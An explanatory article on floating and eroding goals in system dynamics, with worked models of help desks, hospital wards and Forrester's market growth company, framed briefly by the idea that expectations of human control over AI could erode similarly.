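# Floating Goals in System Dynamics: How Performance Standards Erode, and How Fast Expectations of Human Control over AI Could Follow

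## What is a goal that follows past performance?

System dynamics is a method for modelling how companies, economies and other social systems change over time. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the field and published his first paper on it in 1958 and his first book in 1961. The models track quantities that build up or run down, such as an inventory, a workforce or a reputation, and include how each quantity affects its own later growth or decline.

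Many of these models contain a goal, such as the delivery time a company wants to meet or the standard of care a hospital wants to keep. The goal is fixed in the simplest models, but in others it moves over time toward the performance actually achieved, and modellers call this a floating goal. If performance stays poor for long enough, a floating goal falls, and people end up judging the poor performance by a standard that it has lowered. This downward case is called eroding goals. It can arise wherever people base a standard partly on experience, including the degree of control they expect humans to keep over work that artificial intelligence (AI) takes on.

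### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is a quantity that someone could count or measure at a given moment. A flow is a rate at which a stock fills or drains. The usual illustration is a bathtub, which Meadows (2009), in *Thinking in Systems*, uses to introduce the subject: the water in the tub is the stock, the tap is the inflow and the drain is the outflow. If the drain is open and the tub is half empty, and someone then opens the tap until water enters as fast as it leaves, the level holds at half. It does not climb back to where it was. The level at any time is the starting level plus everything that has flowed in, minus everything that has flowed out:

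stock at time t = stock at time 0 + the sum over time of (inflow − outflow)

A stock therefore cannot change instantly. A person can turn a tap in a second, but the tub takes minutes to fill. Meadows also counts non-physical things as stocks, such as self-confidence and good will toward others. The level of performance that people regard as normal is a stock too, which experience raises or lowers bit by bit.

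A feedback loop exists when the level of a stock affects the flows into or out of that same stock. There are two kinds.

- A **balancing loop** works against a gap. Hot coffee in a room at 18°C cools quickly at first and then more slowly, because the rate of cooling depends on the remaining difference in temperature. Iced coffee in the same room warms up to 18°C in the same way.
- A **reinforcing loop** amplifies whatever change is already under way. Money in a savings account earns interest, which then earns interest of its own. The same kind of loop can run downhill: when soil erodes, fewer plants grow, fewer roots hold the soil, and more of it erodes.

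Most real systems contain several loops of both kinds, and the behaviour depends on which of them is strongest at the time.

### The fixed goal: a thermostat

A thermostat is a balancing loop with a goal that somebody has chosen. Call the temperature setting the goal (G) and the actual room temperature the performance (P). The gap is G − P. The standard rule in system dynamics makes the corrective effort proportional to the gap:

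effort = (G − P) / A

Here A is the correction time. If the dial is at 18°C, the room is at 10°C and A is two hours, the room starts warming at 8 / 2 = 4 degrees an hour. When it reaches 14°C, the gap is 4 degrees and the rate is 2 degrees an hour. The room therefore warms more and more slowly as it approaches 18°C. A real furnace switches on and off, so the equation is a smoothed approximation. Barlas and Yasarcan, in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, describe this equation as the most typical way to model an effort to improve something, whether an inventory or the delay in serving customers.

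Suppose the room also loses half a degree an hour, a steady drain (L) on performance. The room stops warming when the effort only just replaces this loss, that is, when (G − P) / A = L. The remaining gap is L × A, here 0.5 × 2 = 1 degree, so the room settles at 17°C even though the furnace is working properly. Meadows's simulated room, where the heat loss varies with the outside temperature, also levels off slightly below its setting of 18°C.

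There are ways to avoid this gap. Householders learn to set the thermostat a little higher than the temperature they want. In Barlas and Yasarcan's model of an organisation, managers similarly estimate how much performance decays by itself and add that amount to the effort. In the simulation, performance starts at 100 and reaches the stated goal of 750.

In each of these cases the goal stays where someone put it. A week of cold evenings does not turn the dial down.

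### A goal that moves

The simplest floating goal uses the thermostat rule a second time, with the roles exchanged. Now the goal closes the gap by moving toward performance:

dG/dt = (P − G) / T

The left-hand side is the rate at which the goal changes. T is the goal adjustment time, and a longer T means slower adjustment. The goal falls when performance is below it, because P − G is then negative, and rises when performance is above it. The goal moves faster when the gap is larger.

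The procedure is called exponential smoothing. At every moment, the estimate moves toward the latest value by a constant fraction of the gap between them. Hines (2004) notes in *Molecules of Structure*, a catalogue of standard model parts, that virtually every system dynamics model uses it somewhere, often to represent what people expect. His example is a consultant who has been selling about one project every two months and then sells two in September. Colleagues raise their expectations somewhat, though not to two a month. If sales stay at two a month, colleagues gradually come to expect that.

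Suppose performance drops once, to a new level P, and stays there. If the goal was G₀ at the time of the drop, then after a time t it is

G(t) = P + (G₀ − P) × e^(−t/T)

The last factor is the share of the original distance that remains. It reaches one half when t = 0.69T, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. After one T, the goal has covered 63% of the distance and 37% remains. After three T only 5% remains, so modellers commonly treat adjustment as nearly complete after three time constants. The goal slows as the remaining distance shrinks; if it kept its initial speed, it would cover the whole distance in one T.

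A hypothetical help desk answers 90% of calls within a minute, a level that staff and customers regard as normal. The desk then loses several employees, and from that day it answers 70% of calls in time. If T is 12 months, the standard at first falls by 20 / 12, or about 1.7 percentage points a month, and then more slowly.

| Months after the drop | Performance (%) | Goal (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
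| 0 | 70 | 90.0 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 70 | 85.6 | 15.6 |
| 8.3 | 70 | 80.0 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 70 | 77.4 | 7.4 |
| 24 | 70 | 72.7 | 2.7 |
| 36 | 70 | 71.0 | 1.0 |

After three years the service is as bad as it was on the first day, but the shortfall people feel has shrunk from 20 points to 1. Anyone who measured dissatisfaction by this shortfall would conclude the problem had nearly gone away.

Under the equation, the standard also rises when performance exceeds it. If the desk had hired replacements after three months and returned to 90%, the standard would have fallen only to 85.6% before rising again, reaching about 88.4% a year later. A short dip in performance therefore lowers the standard slightly and temporarily. The standard falls far only if the shortfall lasts for a time comparable with T.

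The same equation can also be read as a memory, because a smoothed goal is a weighted average of all past performance in which older values count for less. With T at 12 months, performance a year ago has 37% of the weight of performance today, and performance two years ago has about 14%. Nobody needs to keep records of past performance, because the current goal already reflects it, and each new experience shifts the goal a little.

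Under simple smoothing, the goal moves fastest right after the drop, which does not suit every case because people may take a while to notice that anything has changed. Modellers represent this delay by chaining several smoothings together, so that the output of each becomes the target of the next. Three stages are fairly common. If they share the help desk's 12 months equally, with four months each, the standard covers only about 4% of the distance in the first three months, against 22% under simple smoothing. It would still be above 89% when the simple version had fallen to 85.6%. Barlas and Yasarcan chose a three-stage version for their organisation because they thought erosion should not start at once or respond to a passing dip. A standard that has barely moved so far may therefore be stable, or it may be in the early part of this curve.

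### Anchoring and adjustment

The psychological argument that people behave as the equation describes rests on anchoring and adjustment. In this habit of judgement, a person starts from a known value, the anchor, and adjusts it for new information, usually by too little. The equation is also convenient, but that is a poor reason to believe it describes how people behave.

Hines, citing the psychologist Robin Hogarth, describes it as a common strategy and gives an everyday example. Asked how long a paper will take to write, he might start from the week it usually takes him, add 10% because he is tired, and subtract 15% because he knows the subject well. The result, a little under a week, stays close to his starting point.

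In that example the anchor is the same each time. For a standard that people revisit again and again, the natural anchor is the standard they held last time. Suppose the help desk's manager reviews it every month, starts from last month's figure and moves it one-twelfth of the way toward current performance:

new standard = old standard + (1/12) × (performance − old standard)

The manager's standard starts at 90% and falls to 88.3%, then 86.8%, then 85.4%. This is exponential smoothing in monthly steps, and the figures are almost the same as those from the continuous equation. The fraction of the gap that people close in each step is the step length divided by T, so T is longer when people are more reluctant to leave the anchor. Each revision is too small to catch up with performance, but it becomes the anchor for the next, so a long series of revisions brings the standard almost to the level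 of performance.

Hines calls an anchor formed from past judgements a "sea anchor" and applies the idea to prices. A seller has a sense of the fair price and charges more than that when stock is short. If the shortage lasts, the seller begins to regard the higher price as fair and adds the next increase on top of it, so the price keeps rising. The help desk's standard, by contrast, settles at 70%, but only because the example holds performance at 70% whatever people expect.

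The rule has some experimental support. In *Misperceptions of feedback in dynamic decision making*, participants ran a simulated economy and had to invest in enough plant and equipment to satisfy demand. They had complete information about how the economy worked and about its past, but the great majority still produced large and costly swings. A simple rule based on anchoring and adjustment reproduced their decisions quite well. Because participants were choosing investments rather than deciding what performance was acceptable, the experiment makes the rule plausible for standards but doesn't test it for them. A good fit also would not prove that people were anchoring. A workplace in which newcomers gradually replace the people who remember higher performance could produce much the same curve, even if no individual changed their mind.

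### Where the names come from

The literature has at least five names for the pattern, and they overlap.

Forrester's version is the oldest of those in common use. Richardson (2012), in *Fixed and Sliding Goals in Education*, calls the structure "sliding goals" and traces it to Forrester's 1968 article on market growth, which modelled a company whose slow deliveries limit its own sales. Richardson credits Forrester with asking where the goal comes from when he could have simply entered a number. Part of the answer was "traditional performance", a running average of past performance that people come to treat as normal. Barlas and Yasarcan also attribute this term to Forrester, but date it to 1975, when his collected papers reprinted the 1968 article. In their own model, traditional performance is people's belief about how well they can realistically do. They absorb this belief without noticing,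 and it may come to outweigh the goal that management has announced.

"Drift to low performance" is Donella Meadows's phrase. In a newspaper column, Meadows (1991) applied it to polluted beaches, car repair shops and her own jogging goal, which fell from six miles to four, then two, then none. She stressed that the gap between goal and performance closes because the goal slips, and that the reason to act disappears with the gap.

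Peter Senge introduced the pattern to a wide management readership in *The Fifth Discipline* (1990) as one of the "system archetypes", arrangements of feedback loops that recur in many settings. *Drifting Goals* (2016), by the software company isee systems, locates it in the book's second appendix and treats "drifting goals" and "eroding goals" as the same thing. Senge did not invent the archetypes alone. The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes Basics* (2016) thanks others who had worked on the underlying ideas before his book appeared, including John Sterman and John Morecroft.

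Sterman's *Business Dynamics* (2000), a standard system dynamics textbook, has a section headed "Floating goals" in its chapter on modelling decisions, among the ready-made formulas for flow equations. One of the section's exercises concerns goals with both internal and external inputs. The word "floating" is useful because it doesn't imply a direction. Barlas and Yasarcan, who cite Sterman and Senge for the term, use it for a goal that moves up and down with current conditions. Such a goal erodes under persistent failure and may rise after surprising success.

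### Speed, and what else holds the goal

Two people can agree that a standard floats and still expect very different futures for it, partly because they may assume different adjustment times. In Barlas and Yasarcan's simulated improvement programme, traditional performance forms over 30 days, but that figure is a modelling assumption. The equation allows the adjustment time, T, to be a week or a generation, and its actual value can only be found by observation.

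The other reason is that past performance is seldom the only thing a standard rests on. Research on organisations uses the term aspiration level for the performance a decision maker treats as satisfactory. According to *Stretch Goals & Distribution of Performance*, which draws on Richard Cyert and James March's work of 1963, managers set it by looking at their own past goals, their own past performance and the past performance of comparable organisations. A contract, a law or a published target can play a similar part. If E stands for such an outside standard and w for its weight, between 0 and 1, the equation becomes

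dG/dt = (w × E + (1 − w) × P − G) / T

When w is zero, as in the help desk example, the goal drifts all the way to 70%. If a customer contract promises 90% and is given half the weight, the goal settles at 80%, as long as performance stays at 70%. So it helps to know how fast a floating goal moves and what, besides past performance, holds it in place.

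## How can a standard and the performance it governs fall together?

The help desk described earlier answered 70% of calls in time regardless of the standard, so only the standard moved. In most organisations the standard also affects performance, because people try harder when they fall short of it. If the standard drops, they try less hard and performance gets worse, which lowers the standard again.

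### Senge's archetype

Senge's archetype has two balancing loops that respond to the same gap between goal and performance. In the correction loop, people act to close the gap, which raises performance after a delay. In the goal-lowering loop, the gap creates pressure to reduce the goal, which also closes the gap. According to Daniel Kim's *System Archetypes at a Glance*, a one-page summary based on Senge's book, the usual outcome is that people gradually lower the goal and performance drifts down too, sometimes too slowly for the organisation to notice.

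It may seem odd that balancing loops could produce a decline, since each of them closes a gap. Kim and Lannon (1995), in *Systems Archetypes as Structural Pattern Templates*, still attribute the erosion to these two processes alone. The explanation is that the two loops are connected, and a path through both of them forms a third loop:

1. Performance falls short, and people lower the goal a little.
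2. The lower goal makes the gap smaller.
3. With a smaller gap, people put in less corrective effort.
4. Performance ends up lower than it would otherwise have been.
5. The lower performance puts further pressure on the goal.

A drop in the goal therefore comes back as a further drop, which makes this a reinforcing loop.

People have good reasons to prefer lowering the goal. According to The Systems Thinker's *Introducing the Systems Archetypes*, corrective action takes time, money and attention, may not work, and shows results only after a delay. It can also mean admitting that something is wrong, which may start an argument about who is to blame. Lowering the goal avoids all this. isee systems treats floating goals as a special case of another archetype, "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix relieves a symptom and people then neglect the cause.

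The Systems Thinker's article illustrates the pattern with a food company that speeds up its production lines and changes its cooking and storage methods to save money. Sales of its potato snack slip over the next five years, and managers assume people are eating less fried food. After two more years of falling sales they commission research, and consumers say the taste and consistency have got worse. The product had first fallen short of the company's quality standard more than ten years earlier. Managers were focused on costs and let the standard drift instead of investing in equipment or ingredients.

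### Meadows's account

Meadows describes the same loop in *System Traps . . . and Opportunities*, a chapter of *Thinking in Systems*, but adds that people act on performance as they perceive it and tend to believe bad news more than good news. They dismiss the best results as flukes and remember the worst, so they think things are worse than they are. The goal then follows this perceived level, while people tell themselves that they are doing about as well as last year or that everyone else is struggling too. Meadows offers the bias toward bad news as an observation, without measurements.

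She also thinks the pace of a decline matters. A sudden plunge would provoke an agitated effort to correct it, whereas a slow decline can erase the memory of how good things used to be. She compares this to the old story of the frog that stays in slowly heated water until it boils, though she admits she does not know whether the story is true.

One of her examples shows a standard and the thing it governs moving together. In the 1991 newspaper column, Meadows recalled a time when a US federal deficit of $100 billion would have seemed shameful enough to bring down an administration. Later it took $200 billion to cause an outcry in the press, and by 1991 the deficit was heading above $300 billion with hardly any comment. (She did not adjust the figures for inflation or for growth in the economy, so they overstate the change somewhat.)

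She recommends either keeping the standard absolute, whatever happens to performance, or basing it on the best past results instead of the worst. With the second remedy, she argues, the same loop could pull performance upward.

Several forces act at once in this account, and a verbal description cannot show which is strongest or whether the biased perception is necessary for the decline or only makes it worse. A model with two equations is enough to examine both questions.

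### The model without a drain

The model combines the thermostat rule and the floating goal:

dG/dt = (P − G) / T

dP/dt = (G − P) / A − L

As before, T is the goal adjustment time, A the correction time and L the steady drain on performance.

The first case has no drain, so L is zero. A hypothetical hospital ward has always scored 100 on an index of care quality, and everyone regards 100 as normal. Then several nurses leave at once, and the score drops to 80. Performance can recover as the ward recruits and trains replacements, but in the meantime staff and patients are getting used to the poorer care.

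To find out where the ward ends up, multiply the first equation by T and the second by A, then add them. The right-hand sides are P − G and G − P, which cancel. So the quantity T × G + A × P never changes, however much G and P change individually. Movement stops when the two are equal, and both must then be at

(T × G₀ + A × P₀) / (T + A)

where G₀ and P₀ are the values just after the shock. This is a weighted average of the old standard and the reduced performance, and whichever of the two moves more slowly has more influence on the result.

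Suppose ward 1 changes its standard slowly (T is 24 months) but corrects problems quickly (A is 6 months). It settles at (24 × 100 + 6 × 80) / 30 = 96. Ward 2, with the two times reversed, settles at (6 × 100 + 24 × 80) / 30 = 84.

| Months after the shock | Gap in either ward | Ward 1 goal | Ward 1 performance | Ward 2 goal | Ward 2 performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
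| 3 | 10.7 | 98.1 | 87.4 | 92.6 | 81.9 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 97.1 | 91.4 | 88.6 | 82.9 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Eventually | 0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |

The gap shrinks at the same rate in both wards. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a time constant of A × T / (A + T), which is 4.8 months for both. A survey measuring only how far care fell short of expectations would therefore give identical results in the two wards every month, even though ward 1 recovers 16 of the 20 lost points and ward 2 recovers only 4.

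In both wards, the erosion stops by itself when the falling goal meets the rising performance. The reinforcing loop is present throughout, but its only effect is that performance settles below the 100 it would have returned to with a fixed goal.

The loss is permanent, however, because nothing in the equations pulls the ward back toward 100. The ward can settle at any level where goal and performance agree. If ward 1 is at 96 and loses another 20 points in a second wave of departures, it recovers only to 92. A third such wave takes it to 88. The ward replaces the nurses who left each time, but each wave leaves the standard 4 points lower.

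### The model with a drain

A steady drain is like an endless series of small shocks. Experienced nurses might keep leaving faster than new ones learn the work, or the number of patients might grow every month while the staff does not. Suppose the drain takes one point a month off the ward's performance (L = 1), the goal and performance both start at 100, and the correction time is 6 months.

As performance slips, a gap opens and effort increases. The gap stops growing once the drain that widens it balances the two processes that close it. Effort closes the gap at a rate of gap / A, and the falling goal closes it at a rate of gap / T, so the balance is

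gap / A + gap / T = L

which gives

gap = L × A × T / (A + T)

The gap is then constant, so goal and performance must be moving at the same speed. The goal falls at gap / T, and therefore both fall at

L × A / (A + T)

| Goal adjustment time | Steady gap | Fall per month | Performance after 1 year | Performance after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 6.0 | 0 | 94.8 | 94.0 |
| 24 months | 4.8 | 0.2 | 94.1 | 84.2 |
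| 6 months | 3.0 | 0.5 | 92.5 | 68.5 |

The ward whose standard adjusts fastest has the smallest shortfall and therefore the quickest decline, because the shortfall that makes people dissatisfied also makes them act. With a fixed goal, as with the thermostat, the shortfall stays at 6 points and effort replaces the whole point lost each month. When the goal adjusts over 24 months, the shortfall is 4.8 points and effort replaces only 0.8 of each point lost, so performance falls by 0.2 points a month. When it adjusts over 6 months, effort replaces only half of the loss. If people adjusted almost instantly, they would feel almost no shortfall, and performance would fall by nearly the full point every month.

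As at the help desk, few complaints do not mean good performance, and here the worst outcome comes with few complaints. Comparing complaints over time doesn't help much either, because the gap between the standard and performance soon becomes constant and stays that way for as long as the decline continues.

The early performance figures are not much more informative. After a year the three wards are within about 2 points of one another, which would be hard to tell from ordinary variation in most real measurements. After five years the best and worst are more than 25 points apart. If the hospital then fixes its staffing problem and the drain stops, the ward with a fixed goal returns to 100. The ward with an adjustment time of 24 months settles at 88, and the one with 6 months settles at 70, where nobody feels any shortfall.

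The drain on a ward's performance can't stay constant forever, because the score would eventually fall below zero. If the drain weakens as performance gets worse, the decline slows, but the goal and performance still fall together.

### Does it matter whether people are too pessimistic?

In the ward with a drain, people perceive performance accurately and the standard still falls, so the bias Meadows describes isn't necessary for the decline. She says that letting past performance influence standards is a trap "especially" when people have a negative bias, which suggests she saw the bias as an aggravating factor.

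Whether pessimism about performance worsens the decline depends on which decisions it affects. Suppose people in the ward with T at 24 months, A at 6 and a drain of one point a month believe that performance is 5 points worse than it is. If they use this figure both to revise the goal and to decide how hard to work, the ward still declines at 0.2 points a month, as before. Their pessimism lowers the goal, but it also makes the problem look bigger, so they work harder, and the two effects cancel.

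The result is different if the people who do the work see accurate figures and only the goal follows the gloomy impression. With b for the size of the bias, the rate of decline becomes

(L × A + b) / (A + T)

or 11 / 30, about 0.37 points a month, nearly twice as fast. This could happen where staff respond to daily measurements, for example, while a board sets next year's target from its memory of the bad months. Meadows's account does not separate these cases, and the bias is only harmful in one of them.

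The same formula supports her advice to set standards by the best results, and shows how good those results have to be. If the goal follows a level 6 points above average performance, b is −6 and the decline stops. A level 10 points above average would make both goal and performance rise, by about 0.13 points a month. People who stop the decline in this way must live with a 6-point shortfall, just as they would with a fixed goal. (The comparison is with a bias that stays constant. A goal that moves down and up at different speeds is a separate mechanism, which a study of a bank measured.)

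Her point about slow declines needs an extra assumption. In the equations, losing 20 points at once and losing one point a month for 20 months lead to the same final level, which is 96 for a ward with T at 24 and A at 6. The slow loss merely feels milder, because its gap never exceeds 4.7 points, while the sudden loss starts with a gap of 20.

But people may ignore small gaps altogether. If nobody acts, a drain of L produces a gap that levels off at L × T. With a drain of one point a month and an adjustment time of 4 months, the gap stays below 4 points. If people on a ward respond only to gaps of 5 points or more, they would never respond to this one, and performance would fall by the full point each month. They would immediately notice a sudden loss of 20 points. The frog story fits this version of the model because the standard adapts fast enough to keep the gap too small for people to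 notice.

### Does the archetype produce the decline by itself?

Most descriptions of the archetype include no drain. *The System Archetypes* (Braun, 2002), a guide for managers, gives the usual theory that people lower a goal to close the gap between it and the actual condition, and that this makes performance deteriorate over time. Its diagram contains only the goal, the actual condition, the gap, the actions to improve and the pressures to adjust the goal.

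Five years later, Braun questioned whether this structure is sufficient. In *The Dynamics of the Eroding Goals Archetype*, published in the proceedings of the System Dynamics Society's 2007 conference, he hypothesised that a simulation can reproduce the classic decline only if the modeller includes structures outside the archetype's common definition. He added four dimensions of managers' sensitivity in making decisions and used them to reproduce the behaviour that the literature describes.

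The two-equation model supports his main point. Without a drain, it translates the usual diagram directly, and it does not produce the textbook result. As long as the goal is above performance, the first equation makes the goal fall and the second makes performance rise, so they can't both fall, whatever the values of T and A. The ward ends up worse than it was before the shock, but better than it was just after.

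The delay in corrective action, which the usual diagram includes, postpones the rise in performance but doesn't change where it settles, so it is not the missing element. If effort in the ward takes three months to show results, performance stays at 80 for those three months, then rises and settles at the same 96 or 84 as before, because all the effort still takes effect. However, The Systems Thinker's *Systems Archetypes III* (2016) says that this archetype and three others make matters worse in the long run, and that because of delays people keep taking actions that reinforce the problem. The delay would do more damage if people cancelled work in progress when they lowered the goal, but that is another addition to the diagram.

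The confusion probably comes from how people read causal diagrams. An arrow from the goal to effort and on to performance means that a lower goal makes performance lower than it would otherwise have been. Readers can easily take this to mean that performance falls. In Ward 2, however, performance rises from 80 even though the sinking standard holds it down to 84.

Published simulations also tend to add structure to the basic archetype. To demonstrate drifting goals, isee systems built a model of a sales department with unrealistically high quarterly targets. The staff cut prices to meet them. Customers gradually come to regard the low price as fair, and after that a price cut no longer speeds up sales. The targets and the customers' expectations drive much of the model's behavior, and the basic archetype has neither. The isee model also leaves out the fundamental solution, so it can't show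 effort and goal-lowering competing with each other.

The drain is a smaller addition than any of these, because a single constant is enough to turn a partial recovery into a continuing decline, without special assumptions about how managers make decisions. So the model supports Braun's claim that the archetype needs something more, but the addition can be simpler than his. Someone who suspects that a standard is eroding should also look for whatever is steadily reducing performance.

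Even with a drain, the decline follows a straight line, because the correction and goal-lowering loops are strong enough to keep it from accelerating as reinforcing loops often do. Phrases such as "downward spiral" can therefore mislead. The decline would accelerate only if something else were added, such as people losing the ability or the will to improve as performance gets worse.

Barlas and Yasarcan model an effect of this kind. In their simulated improvement programme, people who doubt they can reach the goal by the deadline have less capacity to improve and give more weight to past performance when forming their own goal. Both changes make the deadline harder to meet, which adds to their doubts. In one run, performance starts at 100 and management asks for 450 within 200 days. The participants' own goal erodes at first, recovers between about day 50 and day 175, and then collapses as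 they give up.

Barlas and Yasarcan's results also seem to contradict the ward example on the effect of memory. In the ward, a longer T protects the standard, but they find that the goal erodes more severely when people's sense of past performance takes longer to change, and that it can even drop below current performance.

The two cases differ in the past performance that people remember. The ward begins with a long record of good care, so a standard that changes slowly stays high. The improvement programme begins with poor performance and an ambitious goal that management has just announced. Participants accept the goal at first, but within weeks they fall back on their sense of what they normally achieve. That sense changes slowly, so it stays low even while performance improves.

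## Does the speed of adjustment decide how far standards fall, or only how fast?

In the ward with a steady drain, the goal depended entirely on past performance, and a longer adjustment time slowed the decline but did not stop it. Real standards usually also depend on something else, such as a target announced by management. Forrester's 1968 model of market growth contains a goal of this kind.

### Forrester's growing company

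According to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *A Conceptual Model of Market Growth and Capital Investment*, Forrester built the model after advising young technology companies around Boston. Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, traces the model to a case study of one electronics manufacturer and says it represents the opinions of the firm's senior managers.

The simulated company employs salespeople, who bring in orders. The revenue pays for more salespeople, and the market has no upper limit, so in principle sales can keep growing. But if the factory can't keep up, orders pile up, customers wait longer and some of them stop buying. The company then needs more capacity. It decides how much to order by comparing its delivery delay, the time a customer waits, with a goal for that delay:

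goal = w × management's target + (1 − w) × traditional delay

The traditional delay is a running average of past delays. Because a shorter delay is better, this goal erodes by getting longer.

Mashayekhi (1994), in *A Conventional Versus a System Dynamics Approach to Planning*, reran two of Forrester's simulations over 100 months. Management's target was two months, and the tradition formed over 12 months. In one run the goal stayed at the target (w = 1), and in the other it followed tradition alone (w = 0). The company with the fixed goal grew better. The one with the floating goal did worse than even a third company, which ordered capacity once a year from a sales plan and kept to the plan even when deliveries were late.

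Morecroft ran a version in which the goal also followed tradition alone. The delay started at four months, twice the initial goal. Capacity and sales staff grew for 18 months, then growth faltered, and eventually both declined even though the market was unlimited. Morecroft had also made management more cautious about investing than in his earlier test of the factory, so the decline can't be attributed to the floating goal alone. Mashayekhi's comparison isolates the effect of the goal better, because the goal is what differs between the two runs.

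Mashayekhi's published equations show why the goal matters so much. At best, a salesperson brings in 2.4 times their own salary for the sales budget. Delays reduce this, because salespeople are 73% as effective when customers expect to wait three months, 53% at four months and 38% at five. The sales force therefore stops growing at a delay of about 4.8 months, when each salesperson brings in just enough to cover their own salary.

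The managers in the model are also cautious and order new capacity only when the delay is more than 30% above the goal. With a fixed goal of two months, they start ordering at 2.6 months, well before sales stall. With a traditional goal, the threshold is 30% above the delay they have become used to, so it rises as deliveries slow. Once they are fully used to the delay, it no longer exceeds the goal, and under the rule they cut capacity by roughly 1% a month while customers are still waiting.

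The company with the fixed goal doesn't get its delay down to two months either, at least while it is still expanding, because it orders capacity only when the delay is above 2.6 months. As in the ward with a fixed standard, a lasting shortfall keeps people working on the problem.

The published runs use only the two extremes, but the same equations give a rough idea of what happens in between. Suppose sales have stalled at a delay of 4.8 months and tradition has risen to match. If w is the weight on management's 2-month target, the goal is then 2w + 4.8 × (1 − w) months. Managers order capacity only if 4.8 is more than 1.3 times this goal, which happens when w is above about 0.4. With a lower weight, they order none and the stall continues. The calculation ignores the time new capacity takes to arrive, so the true threshold may be somewhat different.

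A floating goal is only part of this company's trouble. Eberlein and Schoenberg (2020), in *Finding the Loops that Matter*, count 19 feedback loops in the model. Membrillo, Ritchie-Dunham and Garcia Madrid (1999), in *Applying System-Wide Discovery Analysis to the Market Growth model*, point to how departments measure success. Sales staff try to maximise orders, while the factory tries to make full use of its existing capacity. Each aim is reasonable, but together they lengthen the queue.

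Another remedy is to change management's caution rather than the goal. O'Reilly's *Redesign of the Investment Policy* suggests replacing that caution with optimism, so that top management approves more investment than the factory asks for. In Mashayekhi's equations, reversing the 30% margin in this way would make managers order capacity whenever the delay was more than 70% of the goal, so they would keep expanding even after they had become used to slow deliveries.

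Besides the equations, there is some evidence from people playing a business game. *Learning to Manage Growth* (Lyneis, 1998) describes hundreds of plays in which teams of managers or students run a technology company, usually for six simulated years. It lists letting goals erode during temporary problems as a common mistake. Among more than 50 teams from one computer company, those that invested most gained the most market share on average, and investment mostly followed the share a team was aiming for. However, teams chose their own targets, so the ambitious ones may also have been better at the game. Growth also differed considerably between teams that spent similar amounts.

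Lyneis adds that low ambitions can appear to confirm themselves. If a company builds only enough capacity for the sales it forecasts and demand turns out higher, service deteriorates until sales fall back to the forecast. The forecast then looks right to managers, who never see the orders they could have had.

### A goal with a fixed outside weight

Forrester's company has too many moving parts to separate the effect of w from the effect of speed. The ward is simpler. Suppose a regulator publishes a standard of care (E) for the ward, and people give it a weight w when they form their own goal. The rest of the weight goes to M, their memory of past performance:

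G = w × E + (1 − w) × M

dM/dt = (P − M) / T

dP/dt = (G − P) / A − L

As before, A is the correction time and L the drain. T is now the time over which memory adjusts.

Performance stops changing when effort exactly replaces the drain, which requires a gap of L × A between goal and performance. By then memory has caught up, so M equals P. Putting both conditions into the first equation gives the level at which performance settles:

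P = E − L × A / w

T does not appear in this formula, so the speed of adjustment has no effect on how far performance eventually falls, as long as the outside standard has a constant, nonzero weight.

With E at 100, a drain of one point a month and a correction time of six months, performance settles at 94 if people follow the outside standard completely (w = 1). It settles at 88 if w is 0.5, and at 40 if w is 0.1. Below a weight of 0.06 the formula gives a negative number, so the index would reach zero before it settled.

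Dividing by w has such a large effect because each loss lowers the goal, and the lower goal causes a further loss. With a fixed goal, the drain lowers the ward's performance by 6 points. If half the goal depends on memory, that loss eventually lowers the goal by 3 points, which lowers performance by another 3, then 1.5, and so on, for a total of 12. If nine-tenths depends on memory, the losses are 6, 5.4, 4.9 and so on, for a total of 60. With no outside weight, each round lowers performance by as much as the one before, so the decline never stops. In all these cases, T determines only how long the rounds take.

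They can take a very long time. For small w, the time constant for the approach to the final level is about

(A + T) / w

With w at 0.1, that is 120 months if T is 6 and 300 months (25 years) if T is 24. The table shows performance when everything starts at 100.

| Weight of outside standard | Memory adjustment time | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
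| 1 | Any | 94.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 24 months | 94.5 | 90.5 | 88.8 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 93.8 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 24 months | 94.2 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 6 months | 92.8 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 40 |

When the outside standard has half the weight, the two speeds give nearly the same result after ten years, and the final level is a useful guide to what will happen. When it has a tenth of the weight, the wards take decades to reach their final level of 40. The ward with the slower memory is still 16 points better off after ten years, and the staff, the managers and the drain may all have changed before the two wards meet. The speed of adjustment therefore doesn't change the final level, but when the outside standard has little weight, it does affect how far standards fall within the period that anyone is likely to plan for.

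The gap between goal and performance is again a poor measure of how far standards have fallen, because it ends at 6 points in every row, whether the ward has settled at 94 or at 40.

An outside standard also allows recovery. If the drain stops, performance returns to 100 for any w above zero, but with w at zero it stays where goal and performance meet. The return can be as slow as the decline, however, and may take longer than one person's career. If w is 0.1 and the drain stops after five years, then over the next five years the ward with T at 24 months climbs from 85.7 to 91.6, and the ward with T at 6 months climbs from 75.0 to 86.0.

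In the formula, reducing the drain is one way to protect performance, but doubling the weight of the outside standard, E, also halves the loss, as does correcting problems twice as fast. Both calculations assume that E stays fixed. If the regulator revises E to match what wards achieve, E also comes to depend on past performance, and the protection is lost.

### When people allow for the drain

Barlas and Yasarcan model an improvement programme, such as training to raise customer satisfaction, that behaves quite differently with the same kind of goal. Participants work toward their own goal, a weighted average of management's target and traditional performance.

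Performance starts at 100. If the target soon loses all its weight, the participants' own goal erodes and the programme fails. With half the weight on the target, their own goal also falls sharply at first but then recovers, and performance and tradition rise with it until all three approach the target.

In the ward, half the weight left a permanent loss of 12 points. Barlas and Yasarcan's participants have no permanent loss because, whatever their goal, they add enough effort to offset the decay they expect. The L in the formula is only the part of the drain that people don't allow for. If they allow for all of it, L is zero, and performance settles at E for any weight above zero.

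Even an imperfect allowance greatly reduces the eventual loss. Suppose the ward with w at 0.1 loses one point each month, and people routinely replace 0.8 of it and leave 0.2 unplanned. The eventual loss shrinks from 60 points to 0.2 × 6 / 0.1 = 12, so the ward settles at 88 instead of 40. A hospital that knows how many nurses leave in a normal year can recruit that many in advance, rather than wait until care has become bad enough to justify the effort.

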